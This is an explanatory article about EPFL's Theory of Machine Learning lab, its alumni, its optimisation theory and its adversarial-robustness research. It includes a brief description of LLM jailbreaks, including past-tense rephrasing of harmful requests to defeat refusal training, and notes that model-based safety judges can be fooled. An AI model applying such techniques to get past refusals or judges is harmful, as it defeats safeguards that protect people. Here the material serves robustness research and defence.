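# EPFL's Theory of Machine Learning Lab: Its Alumni and Its Ties to Tübingen, ETH Zurich and Penn

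## What is the EPFL lab, and what research surrounds it?

Nicolas Flammarion leads the Theory of Machine Learning (TML) lab, a computer science research group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Its members study why fairly simple training methods find good solutions and how trained models fail when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. The lab has published with researchers at the University of Tübingen, ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, and two of its former members now lead their own research groups at new European institutes for artificial intelligence.

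### Flammarion and his group

Flammarion came to the subject through optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. He received his PhD in 2017 from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, under Alexandre d'Aspremont and Francis Bach, and then worked as a postdoc with Michael I. Jordan at the University of California, Berkeley. His thesis won a French prize for the best thesis in optimisation, according to his EPFL staff page, *Nicolas Flammarion*. In 2021 he shared an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

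EPFL announced his appointment as a tenure-track assistant professor in *Two IC professors appointed* (2019). The announcement doesn't mention the lab, but a professor's group starts with the professor, so 2019 is the sensible date for TML's beginning. He became an associate professor in May 2026, according to the ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026). The Board appoints the professors at both institutes.

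In its 2019 announcement, EPFL described his subject as the design and analysis of "sampling procedures for machine learning". In its later announcement, EPFL (2026) said he aimed to give AI language models a solid scientific basis, to make them cheaper, more secure and more reliable. This contrast proves little by itself, because official announcements follow fashion, but the lab's papers shifted in the same direction.

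EPFL lists five current PhD students: Francesco D'Angelo, Hristo Papazov, Mikhail Terekhov, Gizem Yüce and Oguz Kaan Yüksel. Marc Jourdan, a postdoc, works with Flammarion on the theory of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. He wrote his thesis in Lille on bandit problems, in which a learner must find the best of several options by trying them. EPFL also lists Flammarion in a wider theory group in the same school, alongside specialists in cryptography, coding theory and algorithms.

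Two other groups have names similar to the EPFL lab's. The University of Tübingen has its own Theory of Machine Learning group, whose alumni are listed in *Former members of the "Theory of Machine Learning" group*. It is separate from both the EPFL lab and Matthias Hein's Tübingen group, which has written papers with the EPFL lab. In Lausanne, Jonas Richiardi's TML group at the university hospital and the University of Lausanne (UNIL) applies machine learning to healthcare. Richiardi has an EPFL doctorate and takes EPFL students for projects, as UNIL's *Team* shows, so an "EPFL student at TML in Lausanne" could belong to his group or to the EPFL lab.

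### Optimisation theory and implicit bias

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its errors on a set of examples become small. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A large network can often fit its examples perfectly in many ways, many of which would do badly on new data. Puzzlingly, gradient descent still tends to reach one that does well. Implicit bias is this tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well.

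As a toy case, suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its only training example requires that 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Every point on that line fits, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). Gradient descent on the squared error, started from (0, 0), can move only along the direction (2, 1), because those are the example's input values. So it stops at (2, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The squared error is zero at every solution, so this preference comes from gradient descent.

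We can now write each weight as a product of two others, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂. This is a diagonal linear network, a two-layer network in which each input feature has its own pair of weights. It can make exactly the same predictions as before, but the speed at which u₁ changes now depends on the size of v₁, and vice versa, so whichever product gets ahead grows faster still. If all four new weights start at very small positive values, training ends close to (2.5, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, and the second feature has almost no effect on the predictions. Theorists like these networks because they can work out the whole course of training by hand and still see an effect that a plain linear model lacks. It is much harder to establish whether the same account applies to real networks.

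The lab has pursued this kind of question well beyond toy models. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024) is about a standard training technique that steadily shrinks a network's weights. More recent work is on how transformers, the networks behind language models, learn their attention patterns.

### Robustness, from images to language models

Robustness research assumes an attacker who slightly changes an input so that a model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, an attacker might alter the pixels in a photograph of a cat too little for a person to notice, but enough that a classifier labels it a lorry.

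The threat model defines "slightly" by specifying what an attacker may change, know and try. One common threat model for images lets the attacker read all of the model's weights and shift every colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. In symbols, for an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the model's loss L(f(x + δ), y) while no entry of δ exceeds ε = 8/255 in size. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

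Robust accuracy depends on which attacks were tried. A better attack on the same model can only lower the figure, so a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Researchers in this field therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which they design for the particular model or defence under test.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and has it learn from the altered inputs. This takes a lot of computation, since a good attack needs many gradient steps for every image. One of the lab's early papers, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by Maksym Andriushchenko and Flammarion, studied a faster variant that takes a single step. This variant can collapse without warning. The model still resists the one-step attack it trained against, but an attack with several steps brings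 its robust accuracy close to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion connected the collapse to a loss of local linearity. A single step works only if the loss function is roughly linear around the image, and training had made it curved. They added a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points aligned. The paper combines the lab's two interests by explaining a security problem through what training does to a network.

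The lab began studying the robustness of language models in earnest in 2024. That year its researchers released *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* and *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, and worked with colleagues in Zurich and Pennsylvania on the benchmark JailbreakBench. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give harmful output it was trained to refuse. It can be as simple as rephrasing a request for dangerous instructions as a question about how people did the same thing in the past.

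Text has no natural equivalent of the "8 steps out of 255" limit for images, so the attacker can usually rewrite the whole prompt. Success is also harder to establish, because an image label is right or wrong, whereas a chatbot's answer may be harmful, evasive, or harmful-sounding but useless. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. To measure it, they need a judge, which is a person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak.

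An inaccurate judge can badly distort the measured attack success rate. If an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 requests, and the judge flags all 10 but also flags one in ten of the 90 harmless answers, it adds 9 false successes. The measured rate is then 19%, nearly double the true rate.

More recently the lab has turned to agents, models that carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. *OS-Harm* (2025) is a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate a computer.

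### Who pays for it

Both grants described here fund the lab's safety research. Google lists Flammarion's 2024 award in its Trust & Safety category, for a project on "robust content moderation models", meaning filters meant to keep catching harmful material when someone tries to evade them. According to Google (2024), the programme supported 95 projects in its first year with up to $150,000 each and gave every recipient a contact inside the company.

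Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, funds work on the judge problem. Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion* describes a project to build and evaluate safety judges for language-model agents, with strict tests of accuracy and robustness. The judges need to be robust because a judge that is itself a model can be fooled like any other model. The grant belongs to the AI Safety Science programme, which Schmidt Sciences also lists as Science of Trustworthy AI. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the programme opened with 27 projects. That is an average of about $370,000 each, though Flammarion's own grant may differ. The programme also offered computing support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models, which is useful to a university group that studies commercial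 systems.

### The former members

EPFL lists four former PhD students of Flammarion's. The table adds three former postdocs and Hao Zhao, a master's student and research assistant who worked on instruction fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on example instructions and good responses. The year given is the year of the doctorate. A dash means only that the table doesn't give the person's current post.

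| Former member | Role in the lab | Main subject there | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maksym Andriushchenko | PhD student (2024) | Robustness, jailbreaks | Principal investigator, ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
| Scott Pesme | PhD student (2024) | Optimisation theory | — |
| Maria-Luiza Vladarean | PhD student (2024) | Optimisation theory | — |
| Aditya Varre | PhD student (2026) | Optimisation theory | — |
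| Loucas Pillaud-Vivien | Postdoc | Optimisation theory | — |
| Etienne Boursier | Postdoc | Optimisation theory | — |
| Francesco Croce | Postdoc | Robustness, jailbreaks | Principal investigator, ELLIS Institute Finland |
| Hao Zhao | Master's student, research assistant | Instruction fine-tuning | — |

### ELLIS and the European setting

Both posts mentioned above are at an ELLIS institute, but the name ELLIS covers two rather different things. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems began around 2018 as a network of machine-learning researchers. Its basic part is the unit, a group of scientists who keep their jobs at an existing university or research institute and share a label, events and doctoral students. ELLIS opened 30 units in September 2020 (Cyber Valley, *ELLIS inaugurates 30 research units at leading institutions across Europe*, 2020) and now has 49 in 21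 countries.

ELLIS counts only two institutes, which are new centres with their own money and posts. It wants them to be large enough to compete with the leading universities and companies for staff. Tübingen's came first, with 100 million euros from the Hector Foundation, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *Europe's first ELLIS Institute is launched in Tübingen*. Its recruits run independent research groups and, according to the Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, hold a joint affiliation with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The Finnish institute followed in 2025. Its investigators instead hold tenure-track posts at Finnish universities, and the University of Eastern Finland promises them considerable funding for staff and equipment. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors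 as principal investigators* reports 360 applications for the first round, in which Croce was one of nine appointed.

Flammarion's own tie to ELLIS is fairly loose. EPFL lists him as a Member of the Lausanne unit, which has 20 Fellows, 11 Scholars and 6 Members. The unit dates from 2020 and reports more than 100 joint publications with researchers elsewhere in the network. ELLIS (2026) names Tübingen among the places with which the unit co-supervises students. The unit's totals cover 37 people, many of whom work on medicine, chemistry or materials, so they help little in assessing TML and can't be used to rank robustness labs.

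Some of the research surrounding the lab is older than the lab itself. At the University of Cagliari, Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could use gradients to evade trained classifiers, including a detector of malicious PDF files. At EPFL, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard, who now directs the Lausanne ELLIS unit, published DeepFool in 2016. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer. It treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps to the nearest point where the label would flip, and repeats until the label actually changes.

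Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich approaches the problem from the defender's side. Its system AI² (2018) analyzes a whole region of permitted inputs at once and tries to prove that none of them changes the network's label. Such a proof covers every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented, but the approximations it relies on get looser as networks grow. Fan Yang, also at ETH Zurich, studies robustness in a broader sense that doesn't assume an attacker. The ETH Board, which promoted her on the same day as Flammarion, describes her subject as the unexpected errors that models make on new data and when to trust a prediction.

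In Tübingen, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge devised the Boundary Attack (2018), which needs only a model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original image in small random steps, while keeping the answer wrong. Brendel is now at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where Andriushchenko leads the AI safety and alignment group.

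## Where did the lab's optimisation theorists go?

Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, Etienne Boursier and Scott Pesme moved from Lausanne to research posts in France, Pillaud-Vivien via New York. Aditya Varre finished his doctorate only in 2026. In the lab, all four studied how gradient descent reaches one solution rather than another, mostly in models simple enough to analyse by hand.

### Four careers

Pillaud-Vivien completed his doctorate in Paris in 2020 under Francis Bach, who also supervised Flammarion's. According to his web page *About me*, he was a postdoc in the lab from 2020 to 2022 and then worked in New York until 2023, mostly with Joan Bruna of New York University. He was a Courant Instructor at the university and a fellow of the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. On 2 January 2024 he joined the applied probability team at CERMICS, a mathematics laboratory of École des Ponts near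 Paris (CERMICS, 2024). He is an assistant professor there and still studies gradient methods. In December 2025 he, Bruna and Alberto Bietti published a paper on how gradient flow learns functions that depend on only a few directions of the input.

Boursier was probably a postdoc around 2022 and had moved to Inria, the French national institute for computer science, by 2025. His *Publications by Topic* lists his first papers with Flammarion under 2022, and their 2025 ICML paper gives his affiliations as Inria and Paris-Saclay University. He also works on online learning and on systems of several learners, which have little to do with neural networks.

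Pesme was at EPFL from 2019 to 2024, with five months in Tokyo in 2023. He defended his thesis in June 2024 and became a postdoc with Julien Mairal at Inria Grenoble that October. Pesme has probably left since, because Mairal dates the post 2024–2026 in *Students* but marks his current postdoc as "present". Mairal lists no next job for Pesme.

For Varre the trail stops at the doctorate. There seems to be no public record yet of his thesis title or his next post.

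### One data point, many solutions

Pesme wrote his whole thesis about diagonal linear networks. A single training example is enough to show what decides which solution they reach.

Suppose the input is x = (1, 2) and the correct output is y = 2. The model multiplies the two inputs by β₁ and β₂ and adds them, so every β with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fits perfectly. Among these, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest Euclidean norm, the ordinary length √(β₁² + β₂²). The solution (0, 1) has the smallest ℓ1 norm, |β₁| + |β₂|, which is 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8). It is also sparse, meaning that it ignores some inputs, here the first.

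A plain linear model that starts from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8). In an equivalent form of the diagonal network, we write each βᵢ as pᵢ² − qᵢ² and start every pᵢ and qᵢ at the same positive number α, the scale of initialisation. The model's first prediction is zero for any α.

It matters a great deal. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each p and q changes at a rate proportional to its own size. The weights therefore grow or shrink like money at compound interest, and the second feature's interest rate is twice the first's because its input is twice as large. Let S be the total shortfall of the prediction so far, suitably scaled. Then pᵢ = α·exp(S·xᵢ/2) and qᵢ = α·exp(−S·xᵢ/2), which gives

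βᵢ = α²·(exp(S·xᵢ) − exp(−S·xᵢ)).

For this data point, the ratio β₂/β₁ is exp(S) + exp(−S). If α is large, a tiny S is enough to reach the right output, so the ratio stays close to 2 and the flow ends near (0.4, 0.8). If α is small, S has to become large to produce a significant output, which makes β₂ much larger than β₁.

| Scale α | β₁ | β₂ | β₂/β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 2.0 |
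| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 99.8 |

Blake Woodworth and colleagues had already established the general version of this for gradient flow. But a small α makes training slower to get going, because the starting point is very close to zero, where the gradient vanishes.

### Why noise favours the sparse solution

In practice, developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one or a few randomly chosen examples, so the steps are noisy. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that this noise has the same effect as a smaller initialisation scale α.

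If the chosen example has input x and the model's error on it is r, an SGD step of size γ multiplies pᵢ by (1 − γrxᵢ) and qᵢ by (1 + γrxᵢ). Their product changes by the factor 1 − γ²r²xᵢ², which is below one whether the error is positive or negative. The product pᵢqᵢ therefore keeps shrinking under SGD, as if training had started from a smaller scale, whereas under gradient flow it stays at α². This shrinkage is weaker in ordinary gradient descent with the same step size, because it averages over all the examples before taking the step, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

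Pesme and colleagues derived the effective scale for each feature,

α∞ = α·exp(−2γ·hᵢ·∫L),

where hᵢ is the average of xᵢ² over the training data and ∫L is the loss added up over the whole of training. The more slowly the loss falls, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution. The example with a single data point can't show this part, since there is nothing to choose at random.

Their experiments used 40 examples with 100 features, only five of which affected the output. SGD found a better solution than gradient descent. They then computed α∞ from an SGD run and started gradient descent from that scale, and it reached about the same solution as SGD. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in this kind of network.

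The proof covers a continuous-time model of SGD and needs a sufficiently small step size. Pesme and colleagues also write that the stochastic solution always generalises better, but the theorem shows only that it is closer to the solution of least ℓ1 norm. That helps if few features matter, but the preference for (0, 1) would do harm if the true answer were (0.4, 0.8).

Two later papers from the lab extended the analysis. Pesme and Flammarion, working with Mathieu Even and Suriya Gunasekar, found in 2023 that large steps consistently help SGD find sparse solutions but can hinder gradient descent. They also worked with Hristo Papazov on momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. For step size γ and momentum β, the path depends on the single number γ/(1 − β)². A step of 0.01 with momentum 0.9 should therefore follow roughly the same path as a step of 0.0025 with momentum 0.95.

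### Learning in jumps

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) let α shrink towards zero and worked out the full path of training, including its end point. In this limit, the loss falls in steps, as the weights barely move for a long time, jump, and barely move again. Each pause happens near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill.

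A score for each feature determines the route. The score starts at zero and adds up the downhill slope of the loss for that feature. The feature's β stays at zero while its score is strictly between −1 and 1, but may become positive at 1 or negative at −1. When a score reaches one of these limits, the whole vector β jumps to the best fit whose signs the scores allow.

In the example with x = (1, 2), the initial slopes are 2 and 4. The second feature's score reaches 1 at time ¼, when the first feature's score is only ½. The model then jumps to (0, 1), which fits perfectly, and training ends.

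With more data, a feature can enter with the wrong sign, drop out and come back with the right one. In an example Pesme and Flammarion give with two data points, β goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first feature can't switch sign directly, because its score has to move from 1 to −1 and β₁ is zero in between. When the features are nearly uncorrelated and the true weights are few and well separated in size, the features enter one at a time, largest weight first.

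The result needs almost no assumptions about the data and holds whether there are more features than examples or fewer. Its assumptions about training are strong, though. The steps must be infinitely small, and the starting scale α must tend to zero. Pesme and Flammarion don't estimate how small α must be for the staircase to describe training well. After submitting the paper, they learned that researchers in compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, already had the same algorithm for a different purpose. Their new contribution was the proof that training this network follows that algorithm.

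Pesme thanks Pillaud-Vivien in the paper for introducing him to the topic, and Varre was one of its proofreaders.

### Networks that stop short of a perfect fit

Diagonal linear networks can only compute linear functions of their input, however they are trained. Boursier and Flammarion studied two-layer ReLU networks, which are closer to real networks. The output of a two-layer ReLU network is a sum of terms aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x). Each term is a neuron that responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary.

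If the starting weights are very small, the neurons turn before they grow. A neuron's length changes at a speed proportional to the starting scale, but its direction changes at a speed that doesn't depend on that scale. In this phase, called early alignment, the neurons gather around a few directions that the training data determine, so a network with many neurons can do little more than a network with one neuron for each direction.

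Boursier and Flammarion showed in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) that early alignment can prevent a network from fitting its training data even when it has far more neurons than it needs. They regarded this as a drawback, but in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) they then found a case in which failing to fit the data helps.

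Real data contain errors, and a network that fits every example perfectly also fits the errors. Boursier and Flammarion studied data with a linear pattern plus noise. They proved that with enough examples, the trained network ends up close to ordinary least squares, the best linear fit, no matter how many neurons it has, so it learns the pattern without fitting the noise. The optimisation threshold is the number of examples beyond which training no longer reaches a perfect fit.

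For d input features, the proof requires on the order of d³·log d examples. Ignoring an unspecified constant, that is about 2,300 examples for 10 features and 4.6 million for 100. The guarantee about the end of training accounts for this requirement, since the gathering of directions needs only on the order of d·log d examples.

Researchers who study implicit bias usually assume that training fits the data perfectly, and try to work out which perfect fit it finds. Boursier and Flammarion think that assumption fails for some modern systems. Diffusion models, which generate images, tend to memorise small training sets but not large ones, for instance. They present their network as a toy version of this. Their full proof covers only one restricted kind of data, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that the neurons gather around few directions whenever a small network could have produced the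 labels.

### Why transformers pause

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, found similar points where training stalls in transformers. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. In their task, each training sequence follows its own randomly drawn n-gram rule, so the transformer has to infer the rule from the sequence instead of memorising a single rule.

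In the sequence a b a b b a b a, each symbol appears four times, so a unigram estimate, which only counts symbols, gives a and b equal odds. A bigram estimate counts which symbols followed the earlier occurrences of the last symbol, a. All three were followed by b, so it predicts b.

When Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on 4-gram sequences, the test loss fell in stages, with plateaus at the losses of shorter n-gram estimates. Edelman and colleagues had reported such stages in 2024, but their theory covered only a single training step on bigrams with two symbols. Varre and colleagues explained the plateaus for any n and any number of symbols.

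The gradient is the average, over all sequences, of the model's prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights. Suppose the model has learned the bigram estimate, and that its sensitivity also depends only on the last symbol and the sequence's rule. Using older symbols would improve the prediction, but the errors they could correct are positive in some sequences and negative in others. For a given last symbol these errors cancel, so the gradient doesn't move the weights toward using older symbols.

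The gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. Their proof covers a simplified transformer with two attention layers, where the first attends to symbols by position alone and part of the second is fixed in advance. The theorem explains why training slows down once it reaches such a point, but the evidence for how long a plateau lasts and how training leaves it comes from experiments.

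### Papers written after they left

Boursier and Flammarion published together every year from 2022 to 2025. Boursier lists six joint papers, including the ReLU work and a 2024 paper with Oguz Kaan Yüksel, who is still a student in the lab. Two former members, Boursier and Pesme, also wrote a paper without Flammarion after both had left Lausanne, *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025). Their co-author, Radu-Alexandru Dragomir, had already written a paper with Pesme and Flammarion.

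In grokking, a network fits its training data early on but starts to do well on new data only much later. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir explain this delay by dividing training into a fast phase and a much slower one. In the fast phase, training finds a solution that fits the data. In the slow phase, weight decay moves the network along the set of such solutions towards one with smaller weights. If simpler solutions generalise better, performance on new data improves late.

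The earlier diagonal network is an example of this. When it starts at α = 1, the fast phase ends near (0.394, 0.803). Weak weight decay then shrinks each product pᵢqᵢ at a steady rate, which again has the same effect as lowering α. The solution moves down the rows of the table towards (0, 1), while the training error stays close to zero.

The analysis covers regression, where the model predicts a number, and assumes that the weights stay bounded. In classification, a network that already gets every label right can usually lower its loss further by making its weights larger, so there is no set of solutions with finite weights for training to move along. This is a significant gap because many of the best-known examples of grokking are classification tasks.

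### The link to robustness

All of this is learning theory, not safety research. The theorems are about performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, when nobody is trying to fool the model. EPFL names greater robustness as one of the aims of Flammarion's research, and Andriushchenko co-wrote theory papers in the lab alongside his work on attacks. But explaining why SGD finds sparse solutions does not protect a model against adversarial examples.

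A 2020 paper by Pesme and Flammarion on robust regression deals directly with an adversary, who can change a share η of the training labels by any amount. Under squared error, the most extreme labels can dominate training. Under absolute error, a label that is wrong by a million has no more influence than one that is wrong by ten, and Pesme and Flammarion proved that SGD then still converges to the true weights. The error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η)², so with half the labels corrupted, it takes about four times as many examples to get the same guarantee. However, this adversary has to choose the corruptions without seeing the data, whereas an attacker who builds an adversarial example sees the input and often the model's weights.

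## How are the lab and Matthias Hein's Tübingen group connected?

Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, two of the lab's main robustness researchers, both studied with Matthias Hein before they worked for Flammarion. They worked with both professors on an attack and a public leaderboard that researchers still use to test image classifiers.

### From Saarland to Tübingen and Lausanne

Hein taught at Saarland University from 2011, according to Cyber Valley's *Top researcher appointed Bosch-endowed chair*. He moved to Tübingen in June 2018, when Bosch endowed a professorship there with 5.5 million euros over ten years (University of Tübingen's *Cyber Valley* (2018)).

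Hein's move from Saarland to Tübingen probably explains why sources give different dates for Croce's doctorate. Croce's CV lists it as September 2017 to September 2023, all at Tübingen, but in the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* he dates his time in the group to 2018–2023. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, late 2018) fits both, since it lists Croce at Saarland and Hein at Tübingen. So Croce most likely started with Hein at Saarland in 2017 and followed him to Tübingen later.

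Andriushchenko's master's degree also spanned the two universities. The University of Tübingen's page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein* lists him among Hein's former master's students and gives a PhD at EPFL as his next step. He, Croce and Hein had already written *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), about training networks whose answers provably stay the same under any small change to the input.

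Croce's CV lists four papers with both Hein and Flammarion as co-authors, published between 2020 and 2023. Three are about attacks on image classifiers, and the fourth is about whether networks do better on new data when small changes to their weights barely affect the loss. Croce was still Hein's student for all four. After he moved to EPFL as a postdoc in October 2023, he kept publishing with each professor, but the CV, which runs to early 2025, lists no more papers with both. The joint work seems to have depended on having one of the project's two friends in each city.

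### An attack that needs no gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a model can look robust merely because its gradients are useless, a problem researchers call gradient masking. For example, if a classifier is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss is zero at every pixel. An attack that relies on this gradient will fail to find an adversarial example even if there is one close by.

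*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by using random search. The attacker can't read the model's weights and sees only the score the model gives each class. The attack tries to shrink the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Once the margin is negative, the model misclassifies the input.

The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which shift the colours up or down by the full permitted amount, ε. It then picks a square at random and sets each colour channel in that square to its original value plus or minus ε. It keeps the change if the margin falls, and otherwise discards it and tries another square.

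The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. If the first one covers 5% of a 32-by-32-pixel image, it is 7 pixels wide. The width drops to 5 after 10 of the 10,000 iterations, and from iteration 2,000 onwards the attack changes single pixels. Squares work well because many image networks process pictures with small square filters.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind. It sometimes beat attacks that could read the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a version of random search eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, the sort of result one would expect from an optimisation lab. However, one of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for the square-shaped changes, so the evidence that the attack works is mainly experimental.

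### Four attacks in a fixed order

In 2020 it was hard to tell which published defences against adversarial attacks worked, because their inventors usually ran the tests and chose the attack settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune.

| Attack | What it tests |
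|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Whether a well-run gradient attack on the usual loss succeeds |
| APGD with the DLR loss | Whether the model resists only because its scores are very large |
| FAB | Whether a search for the smallest label-changing alteration finds one within the limit |
| Square Attack | Whether the model still resists an attacker who ignores gradients |

The first two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. PGD normally uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice makes the attack weak. APGD starts with a large step size, 2ε, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

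The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss deals with overconfident classifiers. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 4. The usual loss turns these scores into probabilities and gives the correct class 88%. If we multiply all the scores by 1,000, the model makes the same decision, but the probability rounds to 1 and the gradient disappears. The DLR loss instead uses the ratio (10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = 1/3, which the multiplication doesn't change. AutoAttack uses a variant of this ratio that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

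The four attacks run one after another, and each gets only the images the earlier ones failed to break. Suppose that of 100 test images, 60 survive the first attack and 55 survive all four. The robust accuracy is 55%, because an image counts only if every attack fails on it. An inventor who ran only the first attack would have reported 60%.

On real defences, the difference was sometimes very large. A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the first attack and 0% under the second. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

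Croce and Hein tested 49 models that give the same answer every time. AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had restarted their own attack 180 times. This is strong evidence that researchers had been overstating the field's progress, often because of weak testing. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks helps because nobody can pick a weak setting, even by accident, and because a defense that defeats one attack often leaves the model open to another.

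### RobustBench and its entry rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a permanent public leaderboard. Vikash Sehwag of Princeton and Edoardo Debenedetti, then at EPFL, were joint first authors with Croce and Andriushchenko. The project also distributes many of the models, so researchers can try new attacks on a large collection instead of the same two well-known defences.

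The leaderboard has three restrictions on the models themselves:

- The model's gradients must not be zero in general.
- The model must give the same output whenever it gets the same input.
- The model must not run an optimisation procedure of its own before it answers.

Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks from working without removing the adversarial examples. The rules also exclude some legitimate ideas. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a wider range of entries. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers can temporarily list a model they don't have, but they mark its score as unverified.

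The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the usual limit of 8/255. The top robust accuracy in an early version was 66.56%, from a model published in March 2021. By April 2026 the top score on RobustBench was 73.71%. An ordinary model on the same list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack.

There has been progress, but it is slow and takes a lot of training data. The leading model dates from 2024 and used 300 million synthetic images in training, and no entry on the April 2026 list has a later publication date. It misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones and found the robust models less accurate throughout. On this CIFAR-10 ranking, they were on average 7.6 points less accurate than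 ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

### What a fixed test misses

Because the four attacks never change, a defence can defeat them without being robust, and only an adaptive attack will then reveal the weakness. Croce and colleagues largely accept this, the main objection to RobustBench, but reply that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and skill, and can fail as well. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had found that new adaptive attacks broke many defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack as a minimum test, invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and publishes the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

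AutoAttack also gives a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because something is then probably wrong with the gradients. The idea for the warning came from Xiao and colleagues' defence, listed on the leaderboard as k-Winners-Take-All. Croce and colleagues reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

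| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, the leader | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse takes the leading model and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. This appears to make the model more robust under AutoAttack. But if an attacker replaces the operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, MeanSparse does slightly worse than the model it started from. The automatic warning didn't mark the AutoAttack result as doubtful, so the correction depended on someone doing the extra work. It is still easy to rely on the uncorrected figure. Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust model on CIFAR-10 because he ranks by AutoAttack alone.

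In practice the reply seems good enough for ranking models that resemble each other and too weak for judging a new type of defence.

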